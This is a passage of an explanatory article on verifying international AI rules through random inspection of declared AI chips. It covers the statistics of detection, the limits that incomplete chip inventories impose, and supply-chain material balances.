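# Undeclared AI chips and the limits of random inspection

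## What does a random inspection of AI chips check, and what can it not see?

An undeclared AI chip is a working processor that is missing from the chip list its owner gave inspectors. In some proposals for verifying rules on AI development, a company or state declares the AI chips it holds, and inspectors examine a random sample of them for signs that the owner trained a model in breach of a rule. Sampling spares inspectors from examining every chip, but it covers only the chips on the list. Determining whether the list is complete is a separate and harder problem.

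AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over thousands or millions of small steps. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many linked accelerators. One chip would also take far too long to do the arithmetic. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated that a projected training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would keep one H100 busy for 1.47 million days, or about 4,000 years. Finishing in one year would take about 4,030 H100s, and more in practice, because the estimate assumes every chip works at full speed throughout.

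A cluster of that size needs a lot of power and cooling and is usually in a data center, while data and code take up little room and are easy to copy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues for this reason that controls on computing hardware are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms. But finding the hardware does not show what it is computing. A harmful model and a useful one can be trained on the same machines and may differ only in their code and data. A rule might cap the total computation in a training run or ban code for cyberattacks from the training data. To check compliance with either rule, an inspector needs some record of what the chips computed.

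### The inspection design of 2023

Shavit's paper is an early proposal for getting that record. No one has implemented it, but later work builds on it.

At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) pauses work and copies the weights in memory. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy. The operator stores the copy, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it in advance could swap in other weights just before the copy was made.

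For each hash, the operator must then supply a training transcript: the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that produced those weights. Inspectors re-run parts of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the transcript leads to the recorded weights. This part of the design is unfinished. Researchers have shown ways to fool an earlier method of the same kind, and Shavit left a provably secure method to future work.

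Inspectors examine chips in person, although chips could in principle report their logs remotely, because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Most ways of doing so leave damage that is hard to hide from someone who examines the chip. The inspector draws serial numbers at random from the declared inventory, which lists each chip's identifier and location, and asks to see those chips, either where they are installed or at a neutral site. Each chip's serial number must match the one drawn, which confirms that the owner still has the chip and has not resold it. The inspector then reads the log, compares its hashes with the operator's transcripts, and looks for signs of tampering. This is a list-to-floor check, meaning that it starts from an entry in the inventory and traces it to a physical chip.

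One incriminating chip is enough to expose a run, which keeps the samples small. Suppose an operator declares C chips and uses n of them for a year on a forbidden run. A chip drawn at random took part with probability n/C. It must also hold a snapshot from the run. If chips save f snapshots a day on average and the inspector looks back over D days, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−fD). Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that a single draw exposes the run:

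q = (n/C) × (1 − e^(−fD))

All s draws miss with probability (1 − q)^s. To reach a detection probability p, meaning the chance that the inspection finds a violation if there is one, the inspector therefore needs

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

draws over the year. Shavit took one snapshot per chip every ten days and a 30-day window, so a participating chip carries evidence about 95 percent of the time. For an operator with 100,000 H100s and a run that occupies 314 of them for a year, q is about 0.003, and a 90 percent detection probability takes 771 draws. For the run that needs 4,030 chips, 60 draws are enough. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would occupy only ten H100s for a year, and catching it would take about 24,300.

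The figures apply to runs that use at least twice the permitted amount of computation, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit cannot show a violation. Shavit also considered owners who each lend a few chips to a shared run, and proposed sampling all owners' chips as if they had a single owner. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. This would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had in 2021.

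### Correctness and completeness

In these calculations, C is the number of chips the inspector knows about. Statisticians call the list they sample from the sampling frame, and here it is the declared inventory. A chip that isn't on that list can't be selected, however many draws the inspector makes, so a stated 90 percent applies only to runs on listed chips.

Shavit's chain of guarantees begins with the condition that anyone who trains a large forbidden model must use chips the inspector knows about. He assigned that condition to a separate step, supply-chain monitoring. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips with features small enough for efficient training. A consortium of governments would count the chips those plants produce and track them through packaging to their first owner, and the latest holder would be responsible for any that went missing. A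 directory would then record who owns each chip and register every resale or loss. Shavit acknowledged that without supply-chain monitoring, an operator could secretly stockpile chips and train on them without ever appearing in a sample.

He added that inspectors could validate the directory as part of the same random sampling. Sampling can reveal failures of correctness, where something the operator declared is untrue. For example, if an operator lists a chip and later moves it to a hidden hall, inspectors who draw that entry can find that the chip is missing. But sampling from the directory can't reveal failures of completeness, where the operator left out something it should have declared, because a chip with no entry can't be drawn. An operator could omit an entire cluster this way, and every entry in the directory could still be correct.

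Two further groups of chips weaken the design even where owners are honest. The first is the hundreds of thousands of accelerators that buyers already had by 2023. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. Together with ordinary consumer hardware, these chips limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect. The second group is accelerators that do other work, such as climate modeling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from training, and conceded that some chips would have to go without logging for now. Even if an exempt chip is on the list, an inspector who draws it learns nothing about what it computed.

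*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats completeness as a separate requirement. In its framework, organizations declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for, and verifiers check that these declarations are correct and complete. The paper divides this task into subgoals, which the last column below applies to Shavit's sampling.

| Subgoal | What the inspector has to establish | Can sampling declared chips help? |
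|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses took place as described | Yes, through logs and transcripts |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | Yes, once the transcript is verified |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses | Yes, through the logs |
| 2.B.1 | Known data centers contain no undeclared clusters | No |
| 2.B.2 | No undeclared clusters stand elsewhere | No |

A cluster here is a body of computing equipment, and a data center is a building that houses one or more clusters. An undeclared cluster can therefore sit inside a building that inspectors visit regularly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) had earlier made a coarser distinction between unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. It is useful to separate undeclared clusters in declared buildings from standalone ones because the searches are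 so different. Inspectors can walk through a declared building if the agreement lets them, but they first have to find a standalone cluster.

The table also shows why a larger sample does little to make up for an incomplete list. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will take the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. An owner who expects thorough sampling of declared chips has a strong reason to train on undeclared ones. This approximation ignores violators who split a run between routes, such as declared and hidden clusters. To allow for that, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each part well below the threshold for the whole.

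Completeness in this sense allows for some missing chips, because Baker and colleagues are concerned with work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. A few dozen missing accelerators fall below that scale, but thousands controlled by one owner reach it, even if they are spread across many buildings.

### Where a missing chip can be

A chip can be absent from the declared inventory in four places:

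- It may never have entered the records after manufacture, because the plant that made or packaged it did not report it.
- Someone may have diverted it in transit, so that the paperwork shows one buyer and another received the goods.
- It may stand unlisted inside a declared site, in a rack or a room that the operator left out of the declaration.
- It may be at a site that the owner has not declared at all.

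The categories overlap, because a chip that was never recorded or went missing in transit can't be used for training until someone installs it, at either a declared site or an undeclared one. Inspectors therefore have two chances to notice it, first as a discrepancy in the paperwork and later as hardware that takes up space and draws power.

### Inspections in practice

As of early December 2026, no international regime inspects AI chips in this way. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more research and testing. Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)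 reports that the presidents of the United States and China agreed in September to set up such a channel. When they met again in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of that meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention chip inspections.

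The nearest existing practice is export control enforcement, in which officials make end-use checks, visiting buyers to see whether controlled goods are where they should be and in the right hands. US Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police made such a check at the data center company Megaspeed in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). US controls have since widened. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

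These checks enforce one country's trade rules and involve no training logs, and prosecutors allege that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips despite them. However, inspectors can use the seller's records as well as the buyer's, whereas Shavit's sampling has no such second source when it relies on the operator's declaration alone. A month before the visit to Megaspeed, for example, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company.

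## How much does a hidden cluster weaken a stated confidence level?

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 accelerators and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. At the speed Shavit assumed for an H100, 1,000 chips perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. An inspector examines a random sample of the declared chips. For simplicity, assume that examining any chip used in the run would reveal the run, although in Shavit's design a few would hold no snapshot.

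Write N for the number of declared chips, m for the number that took part in the run, and n for the number of draws. Each draw misses the run with probability 1 − m/N, which is 99 percent here, so the detection probability is about

1 − (1 − m/N)^n

For 299 draws, 0.99^299 is just under 0.05, so the inspector has a 95 percent chance of catching the run. The formula treats each draw as if the inspector had put the previous chip back. Drawing without repeats makes detection slightly more likely, but the difference matters only when the sample is a large part of the list.

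### Chips missing from the list

Now suppose the operator still declares 100,000 chips but leaves some of the run's chips out of the declaration. Let c be the share of the run's chips that the list includes. The inspector can draw only cm of them, and the detection probability falls to about

1 − (1 − cm/N)^n

| Run's chips on the list | Run's chips off the list | Detection with 299 draws | Draws needed for 95 percent |
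|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 95% | 299 |
| 500 | 500 | 78% | 598 |
| 100 | 900 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 990 | 3% | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.3% | 95,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | no number is enough |

If an inspector states a detection probability p on the assumption that the list of chips is complete, the true probability is roughly 1 − (1 − p)^c, where c is the share of the run's chips that are on the list. This approximation holds when the run's chips are a small part of the list. A stated 99 percent therefore drops to 90 percent when half of the run's chips are missing from the list, and to 37 percent when nine tenths are.

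As long as some of the run's chips remain on the list, the inspector can compensate for omitted chips by drawing more samples, but the number needed rises quickly as more chips are left off. If the operator omits all 1,000, even examining every listed chip will not detect the run.

The overall coverage of the list is a poor guide to this risk, because the damage comes from a violator choosing which chips to leave out, and accidental gaps hardly matter. In the last row of the table, the operator owns 101,000 chips and has declared 100,000, so coverage is 99 percent, yet the detection probability is zero. If an operator with 100,000 chips instead loses 1 percent of the entries through clerical error, coverage is also 99 percent, but about 990 of the 99,000 chips on the list are from the run. That is still 1 percent of the list, so 299 draws still catch the run 95 percent of the time.

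### When the inspector does not know where a violation would happen

Inspectors rarely know in advance whether a violator would use listed chips or an undeclared cluster. Let q be the chance that a violation, if there is one, uses an undeclared cluster, and let g be the chance that other checks find that cluster. (This q is unrelated to the one in Shavit's sampling formula.) A violator uses listed chips with probability 1 − q, and the sample catches that run 95 percent of the time. Adding the two possibilities gives an overall detection probability of

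(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × g

With q = 0.3 and g = 0.2, this is 0.665 + 0.06, or 72.5 percent. Examining every listed chip would replace the 0.95 with 1 and raise the total to 76 percent, the maximum for these values of q and g.

The 0.95 follows from the sample size, but q and g need other evidence, and the evidence on g is thin. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a search by the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalog large AI data centers. Epoch AI located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced the ownership of 15.7 million chips to a company. The 15 percent is not an estimate of g. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and had only public sources, so inspectors with legal powers might find more, but the owners of these facilities had no treaty to evade. The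 paper puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, ten times the size of the cluster in this example.

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with the same number for much longer. Budlong wrote in *Expert elicitation and the problem of detecting undeclared activities* that the measures for finding undeclared nuclear work were not well established and their effectiveness was uncertain, which left expert judgment as the main source of figures. Listner, Canty and colleagues (2014) tried to improve on this in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, which sets out four possible methods.

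The simplest way to estimate the probability of detecting an undeclared facility is by analogy with declared ones. Inspectors can reach a 90 percent detection probability inside declared nuclear facilities, so this method assumes 90 percent for undeclared ones if inspectors apply every available measure, and 45 percent if they apply half. Listner and colleagues conceded that validating such a figure is close to impossible. A second method counts past violations that inspectors caught or missed, but few cases are known, and the count omits violations that nobody ever discovered. A third divides the analysis of information into five steps, from planning to dissemination, and multiplies the chances that each step works. If each works 90 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds 59 percent of the time. This method shows where the process is weak, but someone still has to estimate the five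 probabilities. The last method uses Bayes' theorem and needs a starting probability that the state is violating the rules, which is also hard to obtain.

The g of 0.2 used here is therefore an assumption, and so would be any figure that an inspectorate put in its place today.

### A violator who picks the weaker route

Setting q at 0.3 treats the violator's choice as a matter of chance. A violator who knows the odds will choose the route with the lower detection probability, which leaves the inspector with

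min(0.95, g)

or 20 percent in the example. This is the weak-link argument of Baker and colleagues in numbers. Besides leaving out split runs, their argument has a condition about cost: no route may be so expensive that the violator would rather accept a higher risk of discovery on another. Undeclared clusters don't fully meet that condition. The owner has to obtain chips outside the records and then power, cool and staff a site without attracting attention, whereas listed chips are already installed and running.

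Listner and colleagues used a payoff formula for nuclear violations that can take such costs into account. Say a violator gains d if a route succeeds and loses b if inspectors catch the violation. When the chance of escaping detection is β, the expected payoff is

dβ − b(1 − β)

Compliance has a payoff of zero, apart from a small loss from a possible false alarm. A route stops being worthwhile when its detection probability exceeds d/(d + b).

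Suppose the penalty is b = 1 for both routes and a run on listed chips is worth d = 1. Deterring that run takes a detection probability above 50 percent, so the 95 percent sample is more than enough. If the extra trouble of hiding a cluster cuts the value of a hidden run to d = 0.5, deterring it takes a detection probability above 33 percent. At g = 0.2, the hidden cluster has a payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it is still better than complying. The payoff would fall to zero if the difficulties cut d to 0.25, or if the penalty doubled. These values are only illustrative, but they suggest that moderate difficulty in hiding a cluster does not make up for a low g, though extreme difficulty or severe penalties could.

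The same reasoning means that q is not fixed. The more thoroughly inspectors sample listed chips, the more attractive an undeclared cluster becomes. Suppose they examine every listed chip, and in response q rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The chance of detecting a violation is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 percent, down from 72.5 percent. The extra inspections may still be worthwhile, because some operators who would have broken the rule on listed chips might now give up, but those who went ahead would be less likely to be caught.

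### Belief after a clean inspection

After a clean inspection, governments will want to know how likely it is that the operator violated the rule anyway. That depends on both the detection probability and how likely they thought a violation was before the inspection.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 operators violate the rule, which corresponds to a prior belief of 10 percent, and that the 900 compliant operators always pass because neither the sample nor the other checks raise false alarms. If inspectors catch 95 percent of violators, 5 violators also pass, and the chance that an operator with a clean result is a violator is 5 in 905, or 0.6 percent. In the mixed case, where inspectors catch 72.5 percent, 27.5 violators pass on average, and the chance rises to 3 percent. If all 100 violators choose the weaker route, 80 pass, and the chance is about 8 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent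 before the inspection.

| Assumption about violators | Detection probability | Chance of a violation after a clean result | The same, if inspectors examine every listed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use listed chips | 95% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 30 percent use an undeclared cluster | 72.5% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| All choose the weaker route | 20% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

Inspecting more listed chips cannot bring the figure below 2.6 percent. Of the 100 violators in the mixed case, 30 use undeclared clusters, and the other checks find 6 of those. The remaining 24 pass even when inspectors examine every listed chip, and they make up 2.6 percent of the 924 that pass. Only a higher g or a lower q can reduce the figure further.

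A clean result also means that most of the remaining risk lies in undeclared clusters. Violators with undeclared clusters make up 30 percent of all violators before the inspection, but 87 percent of those who pass it (24 of 27.5). Another sample of the same list is therefore unlikely to find much.

With a less trusting prior, the choice of assumption can decide whether a clean inspection meets the verifier's standard. Baker and colleagues give 90 percent confidence as an example of what a verifier might consider sufficient. If the chance of violation starts at 50 percent, a clean inspection lowers it to 4.8 percent on the naive reading, which meets that standard, but only to 21.6 percent in the mixed case, which does not. Examining every listed chip would lower the mixed-case figure only to 19.4 percent. Choosing the prior is also politically awkward. Listner and colleagues noted that an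 inspectorate that wants to avoid discriminating between states would have to give them all the same prior, although this hardly reflects reality.

### Undercoverage in surveys

Survey statisticians use the term "undercoverage" when a sampling frame leaves out part of the population they want to describe. An online questionnaire, for example, cannot reach people without internet access. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), a paper on a global COVID-19 survey, points out that bias from undercoverage does not shrink as the sample grows.

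Suppose half of a population supports a proposal, but 54 percent of the people on the pollster's list do. Polls of 1,000 and 100,000 people from that list will both come out near 54 percent, with margins of error of about 3 points and 0.3 points. The larger poll looks far more certain, although it is just as wrong. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on polling for the 2024 US presidential election, derives the general relationship for close races. If the sampled share of the population and the correlation between people's answers and their presence in the sample both stay the same, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng called this the Big Data Paradox.

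*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found such an error in practice. Two very large surveys, one run by the US Census Bureau with other federal agencies, overestimated vaccination by double digits despite measures to reduce selection bias. The Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses per wave, but its pollsters put extra effort into avoiding that bias. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) objected to part of this analysis because it judges a survey only by how well it estimates a figure for the whole population and makes no allowance for errors in the answers. They found that one of the criticized surveys performed well for its intended purposes.

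The objection applies only partly to chips. A sample from an incomplete inventory can still help check what the operator did with its listed chips. But a statement that the operator made no forbidden run anywhere covers the whole population, so undercoverage weakens it. The effect can also be much larger than in an opinion poll. Leaving 1 percent of people out of a poll can shift a percentage by about one point at most, but an inventory that omits 1 percent of chips can hide the entire violation from inspectors.

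### Why the sample cannot reveal what is missing

Inspectors can't use the sample to estimate the undercoverage and correct for it. Suppose two operators declare identical lists of 100,000 chips, none of which has been used in a forbidden run. One operator owns no other chips. The other has 1,000 more in an unlisted building and is training a forbidden model on them. The two lists give every possible sample the same probability, so a sample doesn't change the odds that the inspector is dealing with one operator rather than the other, even if it includes every chip on the list.

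A listed chip that the operator fails to produce can be a warning about the rest of the inventory, because an operator who has falsified some entries may well have left other chips off the list. But the sample doesn't show how many omissions go with a given number of false entries, so any estimate of the omissions would rest on an assumption about how operators cheat.

Measuring how much of the actual inventory a list covers requires a source outside the list. Survey statisticians compare their totals with an independent count, such as a census. An inspector could similarly compare the declared inventory with a seller's deliveries. If the seller had delivered 101,000 chips and the operator had listed 100,000, the inspector would need an explanation for the other 1,000.

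Such a comparison has to be very precise. If a check proves that an inventory of 100,000 chips is at least 95 percent complete, more than 5,000 chips could still be missing from it, five times as many as the run in the example needs. To rule out that run, the inspector has to account for all but 1 percent of the operator's chips. A limit on the number of missing chips is therefore more informative than a percentage.

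### Existence and completeness in auditing

Auditors face the same problem when they check a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, distinguishes several assertions that a company makes in its accounts. Two of these are existence, which means that the assets in the accounts are real, and completeness, which means that the accounts include everything they should. A list-to-floor check of chips tests existence. A test of completeness has to run in the other direction, from evidence of an object to the entry that should record it.

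The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, states that an auditor who samples recorded items will not detect an understatement caused by omitted ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, the auditor can look for unrecorded purchases in the payments the company made afterward, and for unrecorded sales in its shipping documents.

The standard also separates sampling risk, which falls as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which covers everything else that can go wrong. Nonsampling risk includes choosing a procedure that doesn't fit the question, and it can remain even when the auditor examines every item. A 95 percent confidence level leaves a 5 percent sampling risk, which does not include the nonsampling risk from a hidden cluster.

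Under AS 1105, auditors cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by gathering more of the same type. When they rely on information the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over both. For chip inspectors, the operator's declaration is this kind of information.

Auditors also leave room for errors outside the part they sample. When they sample only part of an account, the PCAOB tells them to tolerate less misstatement there than in the whole account. Similarly, if up to half of a 1,000-chip run might be off the list, an inspector could plan to detect the 500 that remain on it and make 598 draws instead of 299. This works only if there is some reason to believe that at least 500 of the chips are on the list.

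An auditor has an advantage over a chip inspector because an ordinary company needs shipping documents to do business, and an honest bookkeeping error won't remove them. An operator building a secret cluster has every reason to keep the purchase out of all its records, so an inspector needs sources that the operator does not control. AS 1105 likewise treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

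### More samples or better coverage

Sampling more chips takes little effort compared with most other checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that US export officials, or auditors they accredit, draw serial numbers at random and have the owners send in those chips at short notice. This would probably burden owners little, because they already remove chips that fail. At one US supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, more than the 299 in the sample. But officials can request only chips whose serial numbers they have. If they took the numbers from sellers' records, they could also request chips the operator hadn't declared, unless the sellers had failed to record them too.

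In the mixed case, raising the detection probability for listed chips from 95 to 99 percent takes 160 more draws and adds 2.8 points to the overall figure. Examining all the remaining listed chips, nearly 100,000 of them, brings the total gain to 3.5 points. Raising g from 0.2 to about 0.32 also adds 3.5 points. If violators choose the weaker route, more draws add nothing, while each percentage point added to g raises the overall figure by one point until g reaches 0.95.

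Inspectors still could not safely cut the sample until both routes were equally risky. Matching a g of 0.2 would take only 23 draws, but listed chips are the easier route, so a violator would accept more risk to use them. In the payoff example, deterring a run on listed chips requires more than a 50 percent chance of detection, which takes 69 draws. The 299 draws leave a comfortable margin, and past that point money is usually better spent looking for chips outside the list.

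How much a higher g raises the number of visits needed depends on the size of the hidden sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. For a run of 10²⁵ operations spread over sites of 2,048 chips, they would need 329 visits a year if a visit to the right building always uncovers the chips, and 1,525 if it does so only half the time. With sites of 16 chips each, the corresponding numbers are 24,112 and 48,224. All four figures assume that the inspectors know how large the sites are.

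Inspectorates may nevertheless spend more on checking the list than on searching for undeclared chips. Listner and colleagues observed that inspectorates can calculate how effective conventional nuclear inspections are but have avoided doing so for searches for undeclared facilities, which makes spending on those searches harder to justify. Plans for AI show signs of a similar imbalance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international agreements and found that they focus more on keeping monitored chips within the rules than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

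Inspectors also have a reason to spend early on getting every chip onto the list. If they can follow every new chip from the factory into a monitored facility, no more chips can reach hidden sites, and they need to search for existing hidden chips only when an agreement begins. Sampling has to continue for as long as the agreement lasts, because an operator can start a forbidden run on listed chips at any time.

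## Can production and shipment records show how many chips are missing?

Comparing an operator's list with a seller's deliveries is a simple form of material balance, a calculation that nuclear inspectors also use. It starts with the chips an operator held at the beginning of a period, adds those it received, and subtracts those it transferred or retired:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements

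Inspectors compare the result with the number of chips they find. Suppose an operator begins the year with 80,000 accelerators, receives 30,000, sells 6,000 and scraps 3,000. It should have 101,000 left. If inspectors count 100,000, then 1,000 chips are unaccounted for, the same number as in the hidden cluster in the earlier example.

A shortfall appears only for chips that entered the records at some point. If an operator buys 1,000 chips openly and moves them to a secret building, its receipts include them but the inspectors' count does not. If it obtains 1,000 chips that no seller recorded, they are missing from both the receipts and the count, so the two still match. To detect those chips, inspectors have to start their accounting at the factory. They also need a figure for the opening stock, which they have to reconstruct from years of past sales the first time but can carry over from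 the previous balance in later years.

### Errors in the balance

Every entry in the balance can be wrong, and the errors add up. Suppose the operator's opening stock has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 400 chips, its receipts 300, its transfers 100, and its retirements and the final count 200 each. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the whole balance is

√(400² + 300² + 100² + 200² + 200²) ≈ 583 chips

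To accuse no more than 5 percent of honest operators, an inspector has to tolerate any apparent shortfall below about 960 chips. An operator missing 1,000 chips would show a shortfall above that limit only 53 percent of the time. To catch that operator 95 percent of the time with the same rate of false alarms, the inspector would have to cut the typical error to about 300 chips.

Chips have serial numbers, so if inspectors match deliveries to chips one by one, they can learn which chips are missing as well as how many. The statistical treatment matters most where the records contain only totals or dollar values, as most public data do. Some errors also shift every entry in the same direction. If an analyst converts revenue into chip counts using a price that is 5 percent too high, every estimate will be about 5 percent too low, and adding more sales data will not correct it.

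### Who holds the records

An AI chip passes through several companies on its way to a data center. A fabrication plant, or fab, makes the processors on silicon wafers. A packaging plant joins each working processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough for AI work. The chip's designer, such as Nvidia, then sells it, often to a server maker that builds it into a larger machine for the final owner.

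| Record | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers and working processors | Fabs | Depends on an accurate count of defective processors |
| Finished packages | Packaging plants | Does not show who will own the chip |
| Sales | Chip designers | The buyer may be a server maker or distributor |
| Server shipments | Server makers and distributors | Relies on what the buyer says about itself |
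| Imports and exports | Customs offices | Leaves out domestic sales |
| Retirements | Owners and recyclers | A chip recorded as scrap may still work |

Few companies hold the early production records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging of frontier AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on wafers. Inspectors with access to these companies' records would have most of the production figures for a worldwide chip balance.

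Inspectors could also check one company's figures against another's. Suppose each package of a certain model needs six stacks of memory. A plant that received 600,000 stacks could have made at most 100,000 packages, and if it reports 90,000, it has to account for the other 60,000 stacks.

Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other intermediaries, so its sales records often don't identify the company that will use them. Trade data can fill part of this gap. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy only a few hundred high-end chips.

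### Checks at the factory and in transit

Production records are useful only if inspectors can tell whether a factory reports everything it makes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, listed the ways chips could reach undeclared locations and matched each with checks, mostly borrowed from nuclear arms control. The system is hypothetical, not a policy recommendation.

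A fab might declare its machines truthfully but underreport its output. Inspectors could measure production with instruments on the machines or their power supply, and look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials. They could also permanently monitor the fab's perimeter and exits for unreported shipments.

A fab could also run undeclared machines. To find them, Baker suggested searching the building and comparing its actual layout with the declared design, which can reveal secret rooms. Perimeter monitoring would cover machines and components entering the fab as well as chips leaving it. Inspectors might also install cameras and monitor the perimeter at particularly centralized suppliers of chip-making equipment.

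To find an undeclared fab, inspectors would look for its construction with satellites and other national intelligence tools, and check equipment makers' sales for unexplained orders. They could then demand access to a suspicious site through a challenge inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, and will remain so for some years, because the plant would have to be so large and complex. If less advanced chips became enough for a violation, a secret fab would be easier to build, but it would still be easier to find than the data centers using its chips.

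Guarding against diversion in transit requires video surveillance along the whole route, and Baker also listed GPS devices and secure vehicles. Random checks at the destination can then confirm that the chips arrived. A storage site might avoid such a check by claiming that it had just shipped the requested chips elsewhere, so Baker proposed that sites hold chips for a minimum time before shipping them on. To stop owners from falsely reporting chips as scrapped, inspectors could watch the destruction, or rules could require owners to store old chips until they are obsolete.

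Baker judged that combining instruments on machines, searches for undeclared machines, sampling at declared sites and a waiting period before destruction could give at least a 90 percent chance of detecting each attempted violation. This estimate is based on the record of comparable nuclear measures, and nobody has tested the combination on a chip supply chain. The main attraction of this approach is that it depends little on the size of the hidden cluster. Searching for buildings gets much harder as the buildings shrink, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular cluster size at which tracking new chips from the fab stops working. They acknowledge, though, that a violator who needs fewer chips can acquire them more easily during transport.

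A correct count may still include chips that were altered during design or manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to verify that chips have not been compromised at any point from design to fabrication. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defense. This matters for Shavit's inspections because a chip with its logging disabled could appear in every record and still reveal nothing to inspectors. The paper also gives the concentration of the supply chain as one reason chip integrity is hard to verify, although the same concentration makes chips easier to count.

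### A balance for the whole world

No inspectorate has access to these records, but public data allow a rough accounting of the world's accelerators. Epoch AI traced all but 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a company. Of those 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to buyers in China and 3.36 million to others, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They give no calculation for this rough estimate.

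The paper calls these units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity in which one unit equals one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world total, and Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Both shares are consistent with a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips must be lower, because newer models count for more. For instance, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Inspectors would need a separate balance for each model, because they can't match a unit of capacity to a serial number.

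"Traced" also means less here than in an inspection, because nobody followed the chips to their owners. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each vendor sold, mainly from its revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. For Nvidia, it relies on the company's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. It estimates Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 at 21 percent. Epoch AI assigns all of Google's own chips to Google and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers.

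The production and holdings figures in this balance are therefore not independent. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the capacity of Google's own chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If the true figure is at the top of that range, production and Google's holdings both rise by the same amount and the remainder doesn't change, so a secret cluster of these chips would not show up as a gap. The 4.5 million remainder is the capacity left after Epoch AI assigned chips to known owners, and it is little evidence of whether those owners could show the chips to an inspector.

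Several choices in the method could each move the result by more than a large cluster:

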